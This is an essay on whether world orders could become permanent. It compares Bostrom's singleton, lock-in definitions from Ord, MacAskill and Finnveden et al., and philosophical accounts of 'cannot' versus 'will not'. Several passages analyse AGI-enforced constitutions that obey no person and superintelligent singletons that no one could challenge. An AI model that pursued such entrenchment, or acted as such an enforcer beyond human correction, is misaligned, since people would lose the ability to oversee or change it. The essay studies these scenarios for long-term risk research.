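# World orders that cannot change and world orders that choose not to

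## What would make a world order permanent?

A world order is the arrangement that determines who makes the highest decisions for the whole world, and by what rules. The present one has no single authority at the top. Some two hundred states each claim the final say within their own borders, and they bind one another mainly by treaties, many of which they can leave. Political thinkers have argued for centuries over whether a more unified system should replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes proponents' reasons that range from the practical (a remedy for war, poverty or climate change) to the metaphysical (a reflection of a cosmos united under reason or God). Proponents also disagree about what form a world state should take.

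More recently, researchers concerned with humanity's long-term future have asked how long such an order could last, and whether it could last as long as there were people to live under it. History suggests not, since regimes and values have kept changing. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, attributes much of this change to the limits on people who wanted to control the future. They died, they could not fix the values of the next generation, and they could not build institutions that would reliably pursue their goals without them. MacAskill argues that new technologies could remove all of these limits, which would make the historical record a poor guide.

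### Bostrom's singleton

Much of this discussion borrows the term "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In Bostrom's definition, the agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

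A singleton's domain has to include everyone close enough to interfere with it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were that close. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

The definition allows the agency to take almost any form. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also allowed for singletons without a government. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same fundamental values, those cultures and their common values would together count as an agency in his broad sense. Or a moral code might spread that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people obeyed it and could detect those who did not, the holdouts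 would find it in their own interest to join. Independent agents inside a singleton could still pursue their own goals, much as citizens do in a liberal democracy, and the inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide the singleton's aims.

According to Bostrom, each of these forms could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. But a singleton would also lack some safeguards. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system today, other states may overtake it or invade it, its people may emigrate, and more successful neighbours give reformers an example to point to. A singleton that had gone bad would face none of these pressures. They are among the main ways in which political orders have been forced to change, so their absence could help a singleton last longer.

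Near the end of the note, Bostrom remarked that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" because surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might allow it to stop internal challengers from emerging. A year earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) had written that a singleton could be assured of stability only if it had no external competitors and regulated its domestic affairs so that no challenge to its constitution could arise from within.

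This sort of permanence fixes who decides at the highest level and under what rules, but other things can still change. Tax rates, fashions and provincial governments might change every year under an unchanging constitution. Bostrom noted that a singleton could permit novelty and experiment because it could still step in if some development threatened its constitution.

Bostrom's remark about perpetual stability concerns people or groups who try to overturn the order against the will of those in charge. It does not cover changes made by those in charge. The citizens of a world republic could vote to dissolve it, and a world dictator could abdicate. Security technology would not prevent either, because the people who control it would be the ones who want the change. Such an order is permanent only if the people who could end it always choose to keep it.

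### Two kinds of permanence, and three cases

A world order can last indefinitely either because attempts to change it would fail (permanence by incapacity) or because those able to change it reliably decide not to (permanence by stable choice). Forethought makes much the same distinction, between a society that cannot escape its condition and one where the people in power could change their views and alter the society, but won't.

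Three imaginary orders illustrate the difference. All three are singletons, so the comparison does not have to account for outside rivals.

Case A is a charter with no way to amend it. It sets the world's basic rules and would be enforced everywhere, even if every person alive came to detest it. The Forethought essay describes a fairly concrete version, in which a dominant power assigns enforcement of a constitution to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The AGI would have enforcing the constitution as its own goal, and the machines serving as soldiers and police would obey the constitution over any person. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise suggest that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time, with no competing states and with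 AI to help preserve it.

In Case B, the people can amend their charter but vote to keep it, generation after generation. Its text may be identical to that of Case A's charter except for one added article, which lets the people change any part of the charter by vote, including that article. The votes are counted honestly, and anyone may campaign for a change. Daily life under the two charters might look nearly the same to a visitor, but in B a different result at the next vote would end the order.

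In Case C, a ruler could change anything but never will, and the subjects have no power to change anything. This assumes that the ruler does not die or has an endless line of successors with the same mind. MacAskill, for example, imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind to a computer and fills the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Forethought points out that even a global dictatorship would not by itself settle the future, because the dictator might later cede power or reflect at length on their values and change course, which the ruler in Case C is free to do but never does.

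Whether an order can change depends on who would be changing it. In Case A, nobody can change it. In Case B, the people can change it by acting together, though no single voter could do so alone. Case C is a mixture, because the ruler could change the order but makes a stable choice to keep it, while everyone else is incapable of changing it.

### Attempts and successes

A simple formula puts the two kinds of permanence on the same scale. For any period, say a century:

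chance of deliberate change = chance of a serious attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

A serious attempt is one with the kind of backing that would ordinarily be enough to change a political order, such as a majority of the people or a ruler who has made up their mind. This excludes the votes in Case B, where a few delegates may propose an amendment every year and lose. Counting each lost vote as a failed attempt would make Case B look like an order that defeats its opponents, when the people have considered the proposal and chosen to keep the order.

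Two hypothetical orders, with invented numbers, show how deliberate change can be equally unlikely for different reasons. In the first, which resembles Case A, people are often discontented, and the chance of a serious attempt in any century is 0.5. Enforcement is so good that an attempt has only a 0.000001 chance of success, so the chance of deliberate change per century is 0.5 × 0.000001, or 0.0000005. In the second, which resembles Case B, an attempt would have a 0.5 chance of success, but people are so settled in their view that the chance of a serious attempt is 0.000001 per century. The chance of deliberate change per century is again 0.0000005.

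A million years is 10,000 centuries, so each order has about a 0.5% chance of deliberately changing in that time (10,000 × 0.0000005) and a 99.5% chance of lasting. An order with a 0.5 chance per century of an attempt at change, and a 0.1 chance that an attempt succeeds, would be very secure by historical standards. Yet it would have only about a 60% chance of lasting a thousand years and well under a 1% chance of lasting ten thousand. Even the two durable orders are permanent only in a relative sense, since at the same rates each would almost certainly change within a billion years.

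The two orders are equally durable, but for opposite reasons. Over a million years, the first would be expected to face about five thousand serious attempts at change, all of which would probably fail. There is a 99% chance that the second would never face one.

In Case C there is one product for the ruler and one for the subjects, and the order lasts only if both stay small. If the ruler had the second order's figures and the subjects had the first's, the chance of change per century would be roughly the sum of the two products, 0.000001, or about 1% over a million years.

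The arithmetic assumes that the two chances stay the same from one century to the next, which may not hold, especially for the order that relies on defeating its opponents. In a 2003 draft, *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argued that a world state resting on force without recognising its members as equals would be unstable in the long run. People who lack that recognition will struggle for it, suppressing them is a burden, and "coercion alone does not seem enough" to hold the state together. He expected a world state that did recognise everyone as an equal to be highly stable. If Wendt is right, revolts against an order based on force could not keep a success rate as low as one in a million for ten thousand centuries, with a serious revolt in half of them. But he presents the argument as theoretical rather than historical, and he grants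 that unequal orders have survived for long periods. The argument also depends on subjects being able to keep struggling, and the surveillance and mind control in Bostrom's remark would take that ability away. Even Wendt's stable world state would not rely on consent alone, since it would also have the means to prevent secession.

The formula leaves out unintended change. A natural disaster might destroy the machinery of enforcement, and Wendt allows that a shock from outside could break up even his stable world state for a time. Change can also be gradual. Officials might interpret a charter a little differently in each generation until the old words stand for new rules, though nobody set out to amend them. Bostrom's 2004 paper imagines a population of digital minds in which some kinds reproduce faster than others and slowly crowd them out, until the balance on which the constitution depends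 is gone. This could happen without any of the minds intending to change the constitution. He thought that a singleton would have to counter such trends deliberately, for instance by taxing some kinds of agent more heavily than others or by banning the most dangerous.

An order's full hazard rate, meaning the chance that it ends or changes in a given period if it has lasted until then, therefore has to include accident and drift as well as deliberate change. When the chance of deliberate change is as low as one in two million per century, accident and drift could easily make up most of the hazard. The formula doesn't show which of the three cases would withstand them best.

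Writers on the subject use "lock-in" to mean that some important feature of the future is settled for a very long time, but they disagree about whether the term should cover all three cases. The word suggests that change is impossible, which fits Case A. However, Forethought's central examples include people in power who could change things and never do. *What Is Lock In* includes a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel that requires only that the values of an AGI singleton do not change over time.

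Someone who has a say before a world order begins faces a more practical question than what "permanent" should mean. Bostrom warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Suppose this person must choose between the two orders in the worked example, and each has the same 0.5% chance of deliberate change in a million years. If only the odds of escape mattered, neither would be the better choice. Would it still be worse to enter the order that defeats every attempt to change it than the one whose people never try?

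## When is "will not change" different from "cannot change"?

That question assumes that the two orders really differ, which a sceptic might doubt. If the people of Case B will keep their charter for the next million years, their power to amend it may look like a technicality, and "they never will" may amount to "they can't".

Political philosophers have argued over a smaller version of the same problem. People often dismiss a proposal, such as opening every border, as infeasible. They may mean that nobody could carry it out, or only that nobody will. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, begin with the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. Much of the debate is about what "could" means here.

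### Succeeding if they tried

Something can be feasible even if it is very unlikely to happen. *The feasibility issue*, Nicholas Southwood's survey of the debate, makes this point against the simplest proposal, that feasible things are the ones likely to happen. It is virtually certain that Australia won't invade Tuvalu and that Southwood won't do a chicken dance in front of his boss, yet both acts are feasible. In 2007 he and Geoffrey Brennan had proposed a conditional account instead, on which an outcome is feasible for a person or group if they would be reasonably likely to bring it about if they tried. By this standard, the Australian government could resettle refugees in Australia rather than process them offshore, because it would succeed if it tried, even though it is strongly disposed not to try. It could not eradicate recreational drug use however hard it tried.

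Holly Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turns the idea into a conditional probability:

feasibility of an outcome = chance of the outcome, given the best action open to the agent

The formula includes neither the chance that the agent will choose that action nor the effort it would take. In one of her examples, a man could put on his wife's favourite opera in a desperate attempt to save their marriage. It would take all his time and money, but he could do it. Doubling his savings with a single bet at a casino would take almost no effort, but it is less feasible because the bet would probably lose.

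This probability is the chance of success in the earlier formula for deliberate change. In the worked example, the order that defeats its opponents scores 0.000001 for feasibility of change and the order whose people are content scores 0.5, though both are equally unlikely to change. Lawford-Smith also defines a yes-or-no version, in which any chance above zero makes an outcome feasible. The graded version is more useful here because the yes-or-no version would put both orders in the same class. The graded version also makes the difference between "cannot" and "will not" a matter of degree, so an order that defeats nineteen attempts in twenty falls somewhere between the two.

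In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2011) defends leaving the chance of an attempt out of judgements of ability. His opponents hold that a theory of justice must be false if human nature guarantees that people will never live up to it. Estlund replies that people often fail to do things they could do, even easily. On his test, a person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. Ability therefore requires more than possibility. Someone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, but she doesn't have the ability to do it, because she would not tend to succeed if she tried.

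Estlund's character Bill dumps his household rubbish by the roadside and pleads that he is too selfish to stop. Estlund thinks this is no excuse, since apart from his selfishness Bill could easily stop. He then imagines a queue of people behind Bill, each with the same plea. If the plea fails for Bill, it fails for the next person, and for everyone else even if the queue contains the whole human race. The same reasoning applies to Case B. If one citizen who always votes to keep the charter could vote the other way, then so could her neighbour, and a unanimous result is no evidence that anyone was unable to vote against it.

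The sceptic might answer that the result was bound to happen, perhaps because every event, including every vote, follows inevitably from earlier ones. Estlund's test still works on that assumption, because it depends on what would happen if someone tried, which can have an answer even if it was always certain that she would not try. The charter would end in Case B if the people voted for repeal, but it would survive in Case A even if they all demanded repeal.

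Estlund writes about what justice can demand of people, while the question here is how to describe an order that lasts. But his conclusion matters for judging such an order, because a people who keep an unjust charter they could repeal cannot excuse themselves by saying they had no choice.

### Whose ability?

Lawford-Smith's formula leaves out the agent's own motives but includes everyone else's, since other people's motives are part of the agent's circumstances. In her example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving North Korea, because he would succeed if he chose to. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because that depends on Kim lifting the restrictions, which he won't do any time soon. Case C has the same structure, with its ruler in Kim's place.

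A version of this holds even in Case B for a citizen who wants the charter abolished. She can write, organise and stand for office for the rest of her life, and the votes are honest. But the other voters' opinions are settled, so her best efforts might have a one-in-a-million chance of success. She cannot change what the people as a whole choose to keep. She is still better off than a subject in Case C, because nobody will stop her campaigning and each person she persuades is another vote.

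"The people as a whole" needs some care too, because a crowd cannot always act together. Lawford-Smith imagines a vineyard whose grapes will soon spoil. A fruit-pickers' union could pick them because it can make joint decisions and coordinate its members, but a scattering of individuals, only one of whom is willing, could not. In Case B, the vote gives the people a way to act together. In Case A, the people might organise just as well and still be defeated by enforcement.

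A third possibility is that people would succeed in changing their world if they acted together, but they have no way to coordinate. The philosopher Toby Ord includes this among three "unrecoverable dystopias" in *The Precipice* (2020), his book about risks to humanity's long-term potential. In an undesired dystopia, people don't want the world they have, but the structure of society makes it almost impossible for them to act together to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the world as it is and imposes it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have, but they are misguided and it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

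| Imaginary order | Nearest of Ord's dystopias | Who would succeed in changing it | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: a charter with no way to amend it | Undesired | In Case A, nobody. In the dystopia, everyone together, if they could coordinate | Enforcement sustains Case A, while failure to coordinate sustains the dystopia |
| Case B: a people who always vote to keep their charter | Desired | The people, by voting | Case B need not be a bad order |
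| Case C: a ruler who could change anything but never will | Enforced | The ruler, or the ruling few | The subjects of Case C may or may not dislike the order |

The undesired dystopia is the hardest to classify. Suppose everyone obeys hated rules because each person expects the others to punish anyone who doesn't. There is no separate police force, and the order would end within a day if everyone stopped obeying at once. Philosophers disagree about whether people in this position can change their situation.

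In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (2012), Lawford-Smith asks whether the German army had the ability to overthrow Hitler. It had weapons, training and access to him, but she argues that a group's abilities come from its members', so the question is whether individual soldiers could have done their parts. Starting a plot meant confiding in other people, and informants were everywhere, so a soldier who began to plan would soon have confided in the wrong person. The penalty for treason was in all likelihood death. She concludes that the army probably lacked the ability, although nobody was physically holding the soldiers back. Some officers did conspire, and in July 1944 their bomb wounded Hitler without killing him. This fits an account in which feasibility comes in degrees better than a flat "could not", since a coup was possible but unlikely to succeed. By contrast, Sean Aas argues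 in *Distributing Collective Obligation* (2015) that the German army, and perhaps even the people of the world at large, may have had obligations to act together despite their lack of organisation.

In *Abilities and Obligations*, Stephanie Collins argues that even humanity, which is not an agent and cannot make decisions, has abilities. On her definition, an unorganised group can produce an outcome if each member can play a part in a pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. Humanity could therefore arrange for everyone who can touch their nose to do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. Nobody expects this to happen, but Collins thinks nobody would doubt the ability if aliens threatened to destroy the planet otherwise. She sees it as a strength of her definition that people cannot claim inability when they only lack the will.

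By her definition, the people in an undesired dystopia can end it, since each of them can stop obeying. They all want the order gone, but they have no way to know that others will move when they do. As Southwood notes, even if every member of a group could do her part in a joint activity, it doesn't follow that the members could work together as the activity requires. The people have the power to end the order but no way to start using it. It makes sense to count this as a kind of incapacity, but a different one from Case A's, because the remedies differ. A secure way to communicate might end the undesired dystopia in a day, but it would do nothing against the machines that enforce the charter in Case A.

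### When nobody expects to win

The undesired dystopia is also a problem for the earlier formula. A serious attempt to change it, backed by most people, almost never starts, though it would probably work if it did. Its figures could therefore be the same as those of the order that resembles Case B, even though people in that order never try because they are content, while people in the dystopia hate the arrangement and are each waiting for somebody else to go first.

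Something similar could happen in Case A. People usually stop attempting what looks hopeless. After a few dozen crushed revolts, the chance of a serious attempt might fall from the worked example's 0.5 per century to 0.001, or an average of one attempt every hundred thousand years. The chance of deliberate change would then fall from one in two million per century to one in a billion. A historian living between revolts might well conclude that people had come to accept the charter.

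A low rate of attempts is therefore weak evidence of consent. Better evidence would be what people would do if they expected an attempt to succeed. In Case B they would still do nothing, because fear of failure was not holding them back. In Case A the revolts would resume and the enforcers would crush them. In the undesired dystopia people would revolt and succeed, because the order had lasted only as long as they expected others to stay at home.

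The danger of attempting change complicates the matter further. Lawford-Smith's soldiers were deterred by informants, who would have made their plot fail, and by the death penalty, which would have made failure terrible for them. Only the informants made them unable to succeed in the conditional sense. Southwood draws the same line when he rejects accounts that equate the infeasible with the unduly burdensome, which seem to him to be separate questions. An order that shot protesters might still fall if enough people kept marching. If people stayed at home instead, it would be wrong to conclude that they were content or that they could not have won.

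An order could also leave people with a power that they would lose if they tried to use it. In a version of Case B, the machines that run the elections could count votes accurately but be programmed to cancel the next vote if opinion polls ever showed a majority for repeal. This order would work just like Case B until that majority appeared. Collins rejects conditional analyses of ability partly because of cases like this, in which meeting the test's condition would remove the ability. In a sense, these citizens do have the power to repeal the charter today. But the conditional test gives the right answer about whether the order is permanent, since an attempt to change it would fail.

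### Inability in the will

Some people who would succeed if they tried are incapable of trying. Jason Brennan (2014), in *Ought and Can; Can't vs Won't*, suggests that many of us may be not just unwilling but "unable to be willing" to do certain things. Southwood imagines a Michael Phelps with a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and a swimmer drowning in water that contains some harmless ones. Phelps could easily rescue the swimmer if he overcame his fear, but there is no prospect of that. The conditional account seems to imply that he can save the swimmer, which many people find hard to accept.

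A whole people could have the same trouble with their charter. Suppose that in one version of Case B, citizens have lived under the charter for so long that they dread voting against it, and everyone who enters the booth intending to vote for repeal ends up voting to keep it. In another version, the charter bans slavery, and the citizens cannot bring themselves to vote for repeal because it would lift the ban. Neither people will ever repeal the charter, and nothing outside their own minds stands in the way. But the frightened voters would be glad to lose their fear, while the others would be horrified to find that they no longer minded slavery. It is natural to call the first group trapped, but much less natural to call the second group that.

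Estlund calls both conditions "can't will", and he holds that this does not entail "can't do". He gives the example of parents who are persuaded by Plato's scheme for raising infants in common but might be unable to bring themselves to hand over their own. By his test they have the ability, because they would succeed if they tried and didn't give up. He sets aside phobias, compulsions and addictions, and allows that some of these might remove a person's obligations.

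In *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* (2015), David Wiens objects that this test credits people with too much ability. Estlund's *Reply to Wiens* (2015) compares the two positions with an example. Danny starts writing a book but quits as soon as it requires hard work. Claudia works hard on hers but eventually quits because she dreads how readers will receive it. Both would finish if they didn't give up, so by Estlund's test both can write a book. Wiens proposes instead that a person can do something if repeated attempts in good faith would tend to succeed. Danny may still pass this test, since he never tried in good faith, but Claudia fails it.

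Estlund answers with a third author, Tal, who gives up a career in law to write. He works long hours for months, then very reluctantly abandons the book because he wants to be a lawyer. If he would do the same each time he tried, then by Wiens's standard he is unable to write a book. Estlund thinks it more plausible that Tal has made a difficult choice.

Estlund's reply applies to constitutions as well as books. A people might call three conventions to replace their charter, work for years at each, and each time reluctantly vote to keep it. Wiens's standard would count them as unable to replace the charter, but a fair observer would say they thought hard about replacing it and decided not to. Estlund's version seems better for sorting world orders. It does count frightened voters as able to repeal their charter, but that is acceptable as long as the description also mentions their fear. It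 would likewise count beings designed not to want change as able to change their order, whatever one thinks of how they came by their wishes.

Even on Estlund's version, fear sometimes makes a person unable to act. He describes someone climbing a very high ladder. On the lower rungs she would rather not go further, but she could. Higher up, she may be so frightened that she can no longer think straight or keep her balance, and there she might fail even if she kept trying. In Wiens's example, Maggie resolves to tell her husband that she opposes the dictator and wants to help organise a protest, but fear grips her when the time comes to speak. Estlund holds that Maggie was able to speak if she merely gave in to the fear, but not if it seized her muscles or broke down her capacity to deliberate. An order that kept its people in this second state would be unable to change, even if its charter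 allowed amendments.

People may also fail to try because it never occurs to them. *Which Limitations Block Requirements?*, a critique of Estlund's later work, argues that he has no principled way to separate limits on what people can think from limits on what they can want. This could matter a good deal for a very old order. After a million years without a rival, its citizens might find a different charter almost impossible to imagine, and it would be hard to say whether they had chosen to keep the old one.

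### How long, and with what fixed

Ability also depends on how much time people have. Lawford-Smith notes that she can't speak Portuguese but could enrol in a class, so she has the ability to speak it later. If a charter allowed a vote on its own repeal only once a century, its people might be unable to change it this year but able to change it within a hundred years. Lawford-Smith also observes that reformers can gradually wear down an obstacle they cannot remove at once, for instance by using education to change attitudes. In a world order, a minority with no chance of winning the next vote could therefore have a fair chance two centuries later.

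Allowing more time can also make the notion of ability too broad. Countries could all take steps now that would later enable them to end global poverty together. Lawford-Smith does not want to call the end of poverty feasible on that ground, because doing so would ignore how hard it is to get all of them to act. Similarly, it would be misleading to tell the people of an undesired dystopia that they can leave at any time because some sequence of actions, by billions of people over five hundred years, would get them out.

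The outcome also needs to be specified. According to Collins, the East Germans were more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969 if their joint efforts would have succeeded in a wider range of circumstances in 1989. She adds that in early 1989 no group was able to make it fall on 9 November in particular. Likewise, the subjects of a world order might be able to wreck it but not to replace it with the one they want. The order would not be permanent for them, though the prospect of chaos might be reason enough to leave it alone.

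The distinction between "will not" and "cannot" also depends on which facts we treat as fixed. If we treat everything as fixed, including what each person is going to choose, nobody can do anything except what they actually do. Case B is then as unchangeable as Case A, and the sceptic is right. If we treat only logic and the laws of nature as fixed, almost any order can change, including Case A, since no law of physics prevents all of its enforcing machines from breaking down at once. Neither approach is much use to someone who has to choose between orders.

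Wiens (2014) takes a middle course by tying feasibility to available resources. Southwood reports that in a later version these include institutions, technology and people's capacity for motivation as well as money. He objects that "capacity" brings back the puzzle the account was meant to solve. Lawford-Smith's rule avoids this difficulty by taking the agent's circumstances as they are, including what other people want, and leaving only the agent's own choice open.

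Her rule can be used to test claims that a world order cannot change. Anyone making such a claim should say who cannot change it, over what period, and which facts count as fixed. The claim is true if that person or group would probably fail within that period, given those facts, even if they tried and did not give up.

In Case C, for example, the ruler could end the order at any time. The subjects could not end it while the army stayed loyal, however long they tried, but might do so within a week if the army changed sides.

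## Which kind of permanence counts as lock-in?

Writers who call some feature of the future "locked in" rarely say who would be unable to change it. Some mean that nobody could change it, while others mean only that nobody will, or make no claim about ability. Case A counts as lock-in on almost any definition, but Cases B and C count only on some.

### From "almost impossible" to "very unlikely"

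Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in as occurring when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". *Value lock-in*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, is stricter and narrower. It reserves the term for cases in which the values that will shape the far future of life from Earth "can no longer be altered". Both definitions concern the ability to make changes, but neither specifies whose ability.

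Other authors defined lock-in by how long things last. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky used the word on his blog Cold Takes for a world in which key things about society, such as who is in power or which religions dominate, stay in place "indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years". He contrasted this with "dynamism", in which the same things change over decades, centuries or millennia. An order that people could change but never do would therefore count as lock-in. The definition in Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) is similar in this respect, since it requires only that the values of an AGI singleton stay the same.

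MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) also defines value lock-in by duration, as an event that makes a single value system, or a set of them, "persist for an extremely long time" (quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*). But the book's illustrations are about difficulty. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes a passage that compares society to molten glass, which might at some point cool and "become much harder to change". Another passage describes ideological change after the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when rival philosophies competed in ancient China, as still possible but much more difficult than before. Difficulty and duration usually go together, because things that are hard to change tend to last, but the charter in Case B lasts although one vote would end it.

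In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the same book says that an ideology backed by AGI could last as long as civilisation because no competing value systems would be left to dislodge it. This is neither quite an inability to change nor quite a choice not to, because nobody would hold a rival ideology even though nobody would be stopping one.

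In 2022 Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman proposed a definition based on uncertainty. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the later web version of their paper, a feature of the future is locked in at a certain time if there was "notable uncertainty" beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterwards. Suppose three charters compete to govern the world, and each has a one-in-three chance of being in force a million years later. If one of them wins and its chance rises to 99.5%, it is locked in. The definition applies equally whether the charter is likely to last because machines would defeat every revolt or because people are content.

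Finnveden and his co-authors focus mainly on "global value lock-in". Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. They also count a lock-in that eventually ends, for example when an alien civilisation arrives after a billion years, if it lasts for at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is.

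The probability assigned to an outcome depends on what the observer knows, so the paper uses the forecast that a "hyper-informed" observer would make after watching millions of civilisations like ours. This observer still treats effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as random.

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of and concludes that lock-in is a large amount of predictable path-dependence, in which early events make a lasting difference to later ones. There is no sharp line between the two, because the definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" and sets three conditions for it. The effect must be one that could easily not have happened. It must be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation,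 assuming civilisation lasts a long time. And it must predictably change the expected value of the future, meaning the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability.

MacAskill treats lock-in as a matter of degree. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century.

A later post, *Here Are The Pathways*, by the founder of Formation Research, uses a looser definition, under which something about the world, usually a bad part of human culture, is locked in if it stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer. The author calls this "a bit vague" and suggests that MacAskill's term might be more precise, but keeps "lock-in" because it is short and gets the point across.

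### Why not define lock-in by ability?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and his co-authors quote Ord's definition and explain why they do not use it. Applying it requires specifying which entities exist and what options each has. They say this is often difficult, for example when someone created the entities to "disprefer" certain changes.

Suppose the founder of a world order designs its future citizens to dislike the idea of repealing its charter. They hold honest votes on repeal and always keep the charter. If they have the option of repeal, the charter is not locked in, even though the founder has fixed it as firmly as any army could. If they do not, someone has to explain why their dislike of repeal removes the option, when an ordinary voter's dislike of a candidate does not remove the option of voting for him.

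On the conditional account of feasibility, the citizens can repeal the charter because they would succeed if they tried. This answer is clear and may be right, but it means that a definition of lock-in based on ability leaves out one of the most reliable ways to make an order last. The problem with the definition is therefore more this unwelcome result than any difficulty in applying it.

MacAskill makes that complaint directly. He thinks "lock-in" suggests a state society cannot escape, perhaps because nobody has a good way out, and so leaves out rulers who could change their minds but never will. He regards these rulers as central cases because he is arguing against the view that, except for human extinction, the effects of anything people do now will eventually "wash out". A dictator who never relents would be as good a counterexample as a charter nobody can amend, since the effects would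 last in either case.

One of Ord's own examples of an unrecoverable dystopia does not fit a strict reading of his definition either. In the "desired dystopia", people want the world they have. With votes or some other way of acting together, they might well succeed in changing it if they tried. It counts as almost impossible to change only if their misguided wishes are part of the obstacle. Including those wishes is reasonable when estimating whether a society will ever improve, but it makes "almost impossible to change" mean nearly the same as "very unlikely to change".

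MacAskill also considers a simpler definition, on which a state of society is locked in if it is highly likely to persist. It is hard to decide what should count as persisting. If the standard is too loose, almost anything qualifies. Governments of some kind have existed for thousands of years, but it would be odd to say that government is locked in. If the standard is too strict, it excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, because the society's condition keeps changing even though the range of conditions stays the same.

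Some events also settle the future without fixing any particular arrangement. MacAskill imagines that either the United States or China becomes dominant after the invention of superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change so much over the following centuries that no institution from the time of the victory survives. The long-run future could still be very different from what it would have been if the other country had won. A definition based on uncertainty can include this event, but one that requires a state of affairs to persist is hard to apply to it.

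### What a probability leaves out

Finnveden et al. concede that a disadvantage of their definition is that it does not separate "a rash decision to lock-in an individual's current best guess" about society from a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has already reflected so much, but is still open to doing so. In both cases the uncertainty is gone, and the definition does not depend on how that happened.

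Suppose a future society has debated its ban on slavery for centuries, heard every objection anyone can think of, and has only a tiny chance of ever lifting the ban. Under the uncertainty-based definition, that ban is locked in, just as a ban on criticising the government would be if machines enforced it and nobody could switch them off. Most people would want a word that applied only to the second ban.

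The authors can reply that they never meant lock-in to be bad by definition. They say it might be good to make some things, such as basic human rights, predictably true for a very long time, and that some stability may be needed to prevent bad values from taking over later. Their position is consistent, but many readers hear the word as a warning. Karnofsky calls lock-in a scary possibility by default, and the Formation Research post is mainly about how to prevent it. Someone who hears that a society has locked in its values will probably not picture a population that has thought hard and agreed.

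Ord's book suggests a principle of "locking-in the minimisation of lock-in", which means quite different things under the two kinds of definition. If lock-in means that people cannot change things, the principle recommends making one rule very hard to change, namely a rule against taking away future people's options. Case B would satisfy it, as long as nobody could abolish the vote. If lock-in means that the outcome is predictable, Case B fails, because everyone can predict the result of the next vote. An order that chose its charter by lottery every century would do better, even if the people hated the lottery and could not stop it, which can't be what anyone who cares about keeping the future open has in mind.

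A defender of the probability-based definition would answer that the lottery is itself a locked-in feature, so the lottery order has not minimised lock-in. This is correct, and it shows that whether an order counts as locked in depends heavily on which feature we choose. But it does not explain why the people of Case B, who can change their charter whenever they like, should worry about being predictable.

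There is also a practical argument for defining lock-in by whether people can change a world order rather than whether they would want to. Nobody can consult the hyper-informed observer, and forecasts of what billions of people will want in a million years are little more than guesses. It is easier to find out whether a charter has an amendment procedure, who counts the votes and whom the army obeys. However, these facts show only what people can do now or fairly soon. Claiming that nobody will be able to amend a charter for a million years requires forecasting whether its enforcement will keep working, which may be no easier than forecasting public opinion.

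### The cases under each definition

In the table below, the "rash founder" writes down her best guess about how society should work and builds machines to enforce it forever. The "thoughtful society" can vote, has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. Both orders are assumed to last.

| Order | Almost impossible to change (Ord) | Persists for a very long time (MacAskill's 2022 book, Formation Research) | Large fall in uncertainty (*AGI and Lock-in*) |
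|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: no way to amend the charter | Locked in | Locked in | Locked in, if another charter might have won |
| Case B: the people always vote to keep it | Not locked in for the people together, but close to it for a lone dissenter | Locked in | Locked in, if the people might have settled on another charter |
| Case C: a ruler who never changes anything | Not locked in for the ruler, locked in for the subjects | Locked in | Locked in, if another ruler or policy might have won |
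| The rash founder | Locked in | Locked in | Locked in |
| The thoughtful society | Not locked in | Locked in | Locked in, unless reflection would have led to the same values from any starting point |

Only the ability-based definition separates the rash founder from the thoughtful society, and it does so because of the machines. If the founder had ruled in person and been able to change her mind, her order would have the structure of Case C. On Ord's definition it would then not be locked in for her, even if she had decided hastily and stubbornly refused to reconsider. So ability is an imperfect stand-in for openness to argument.

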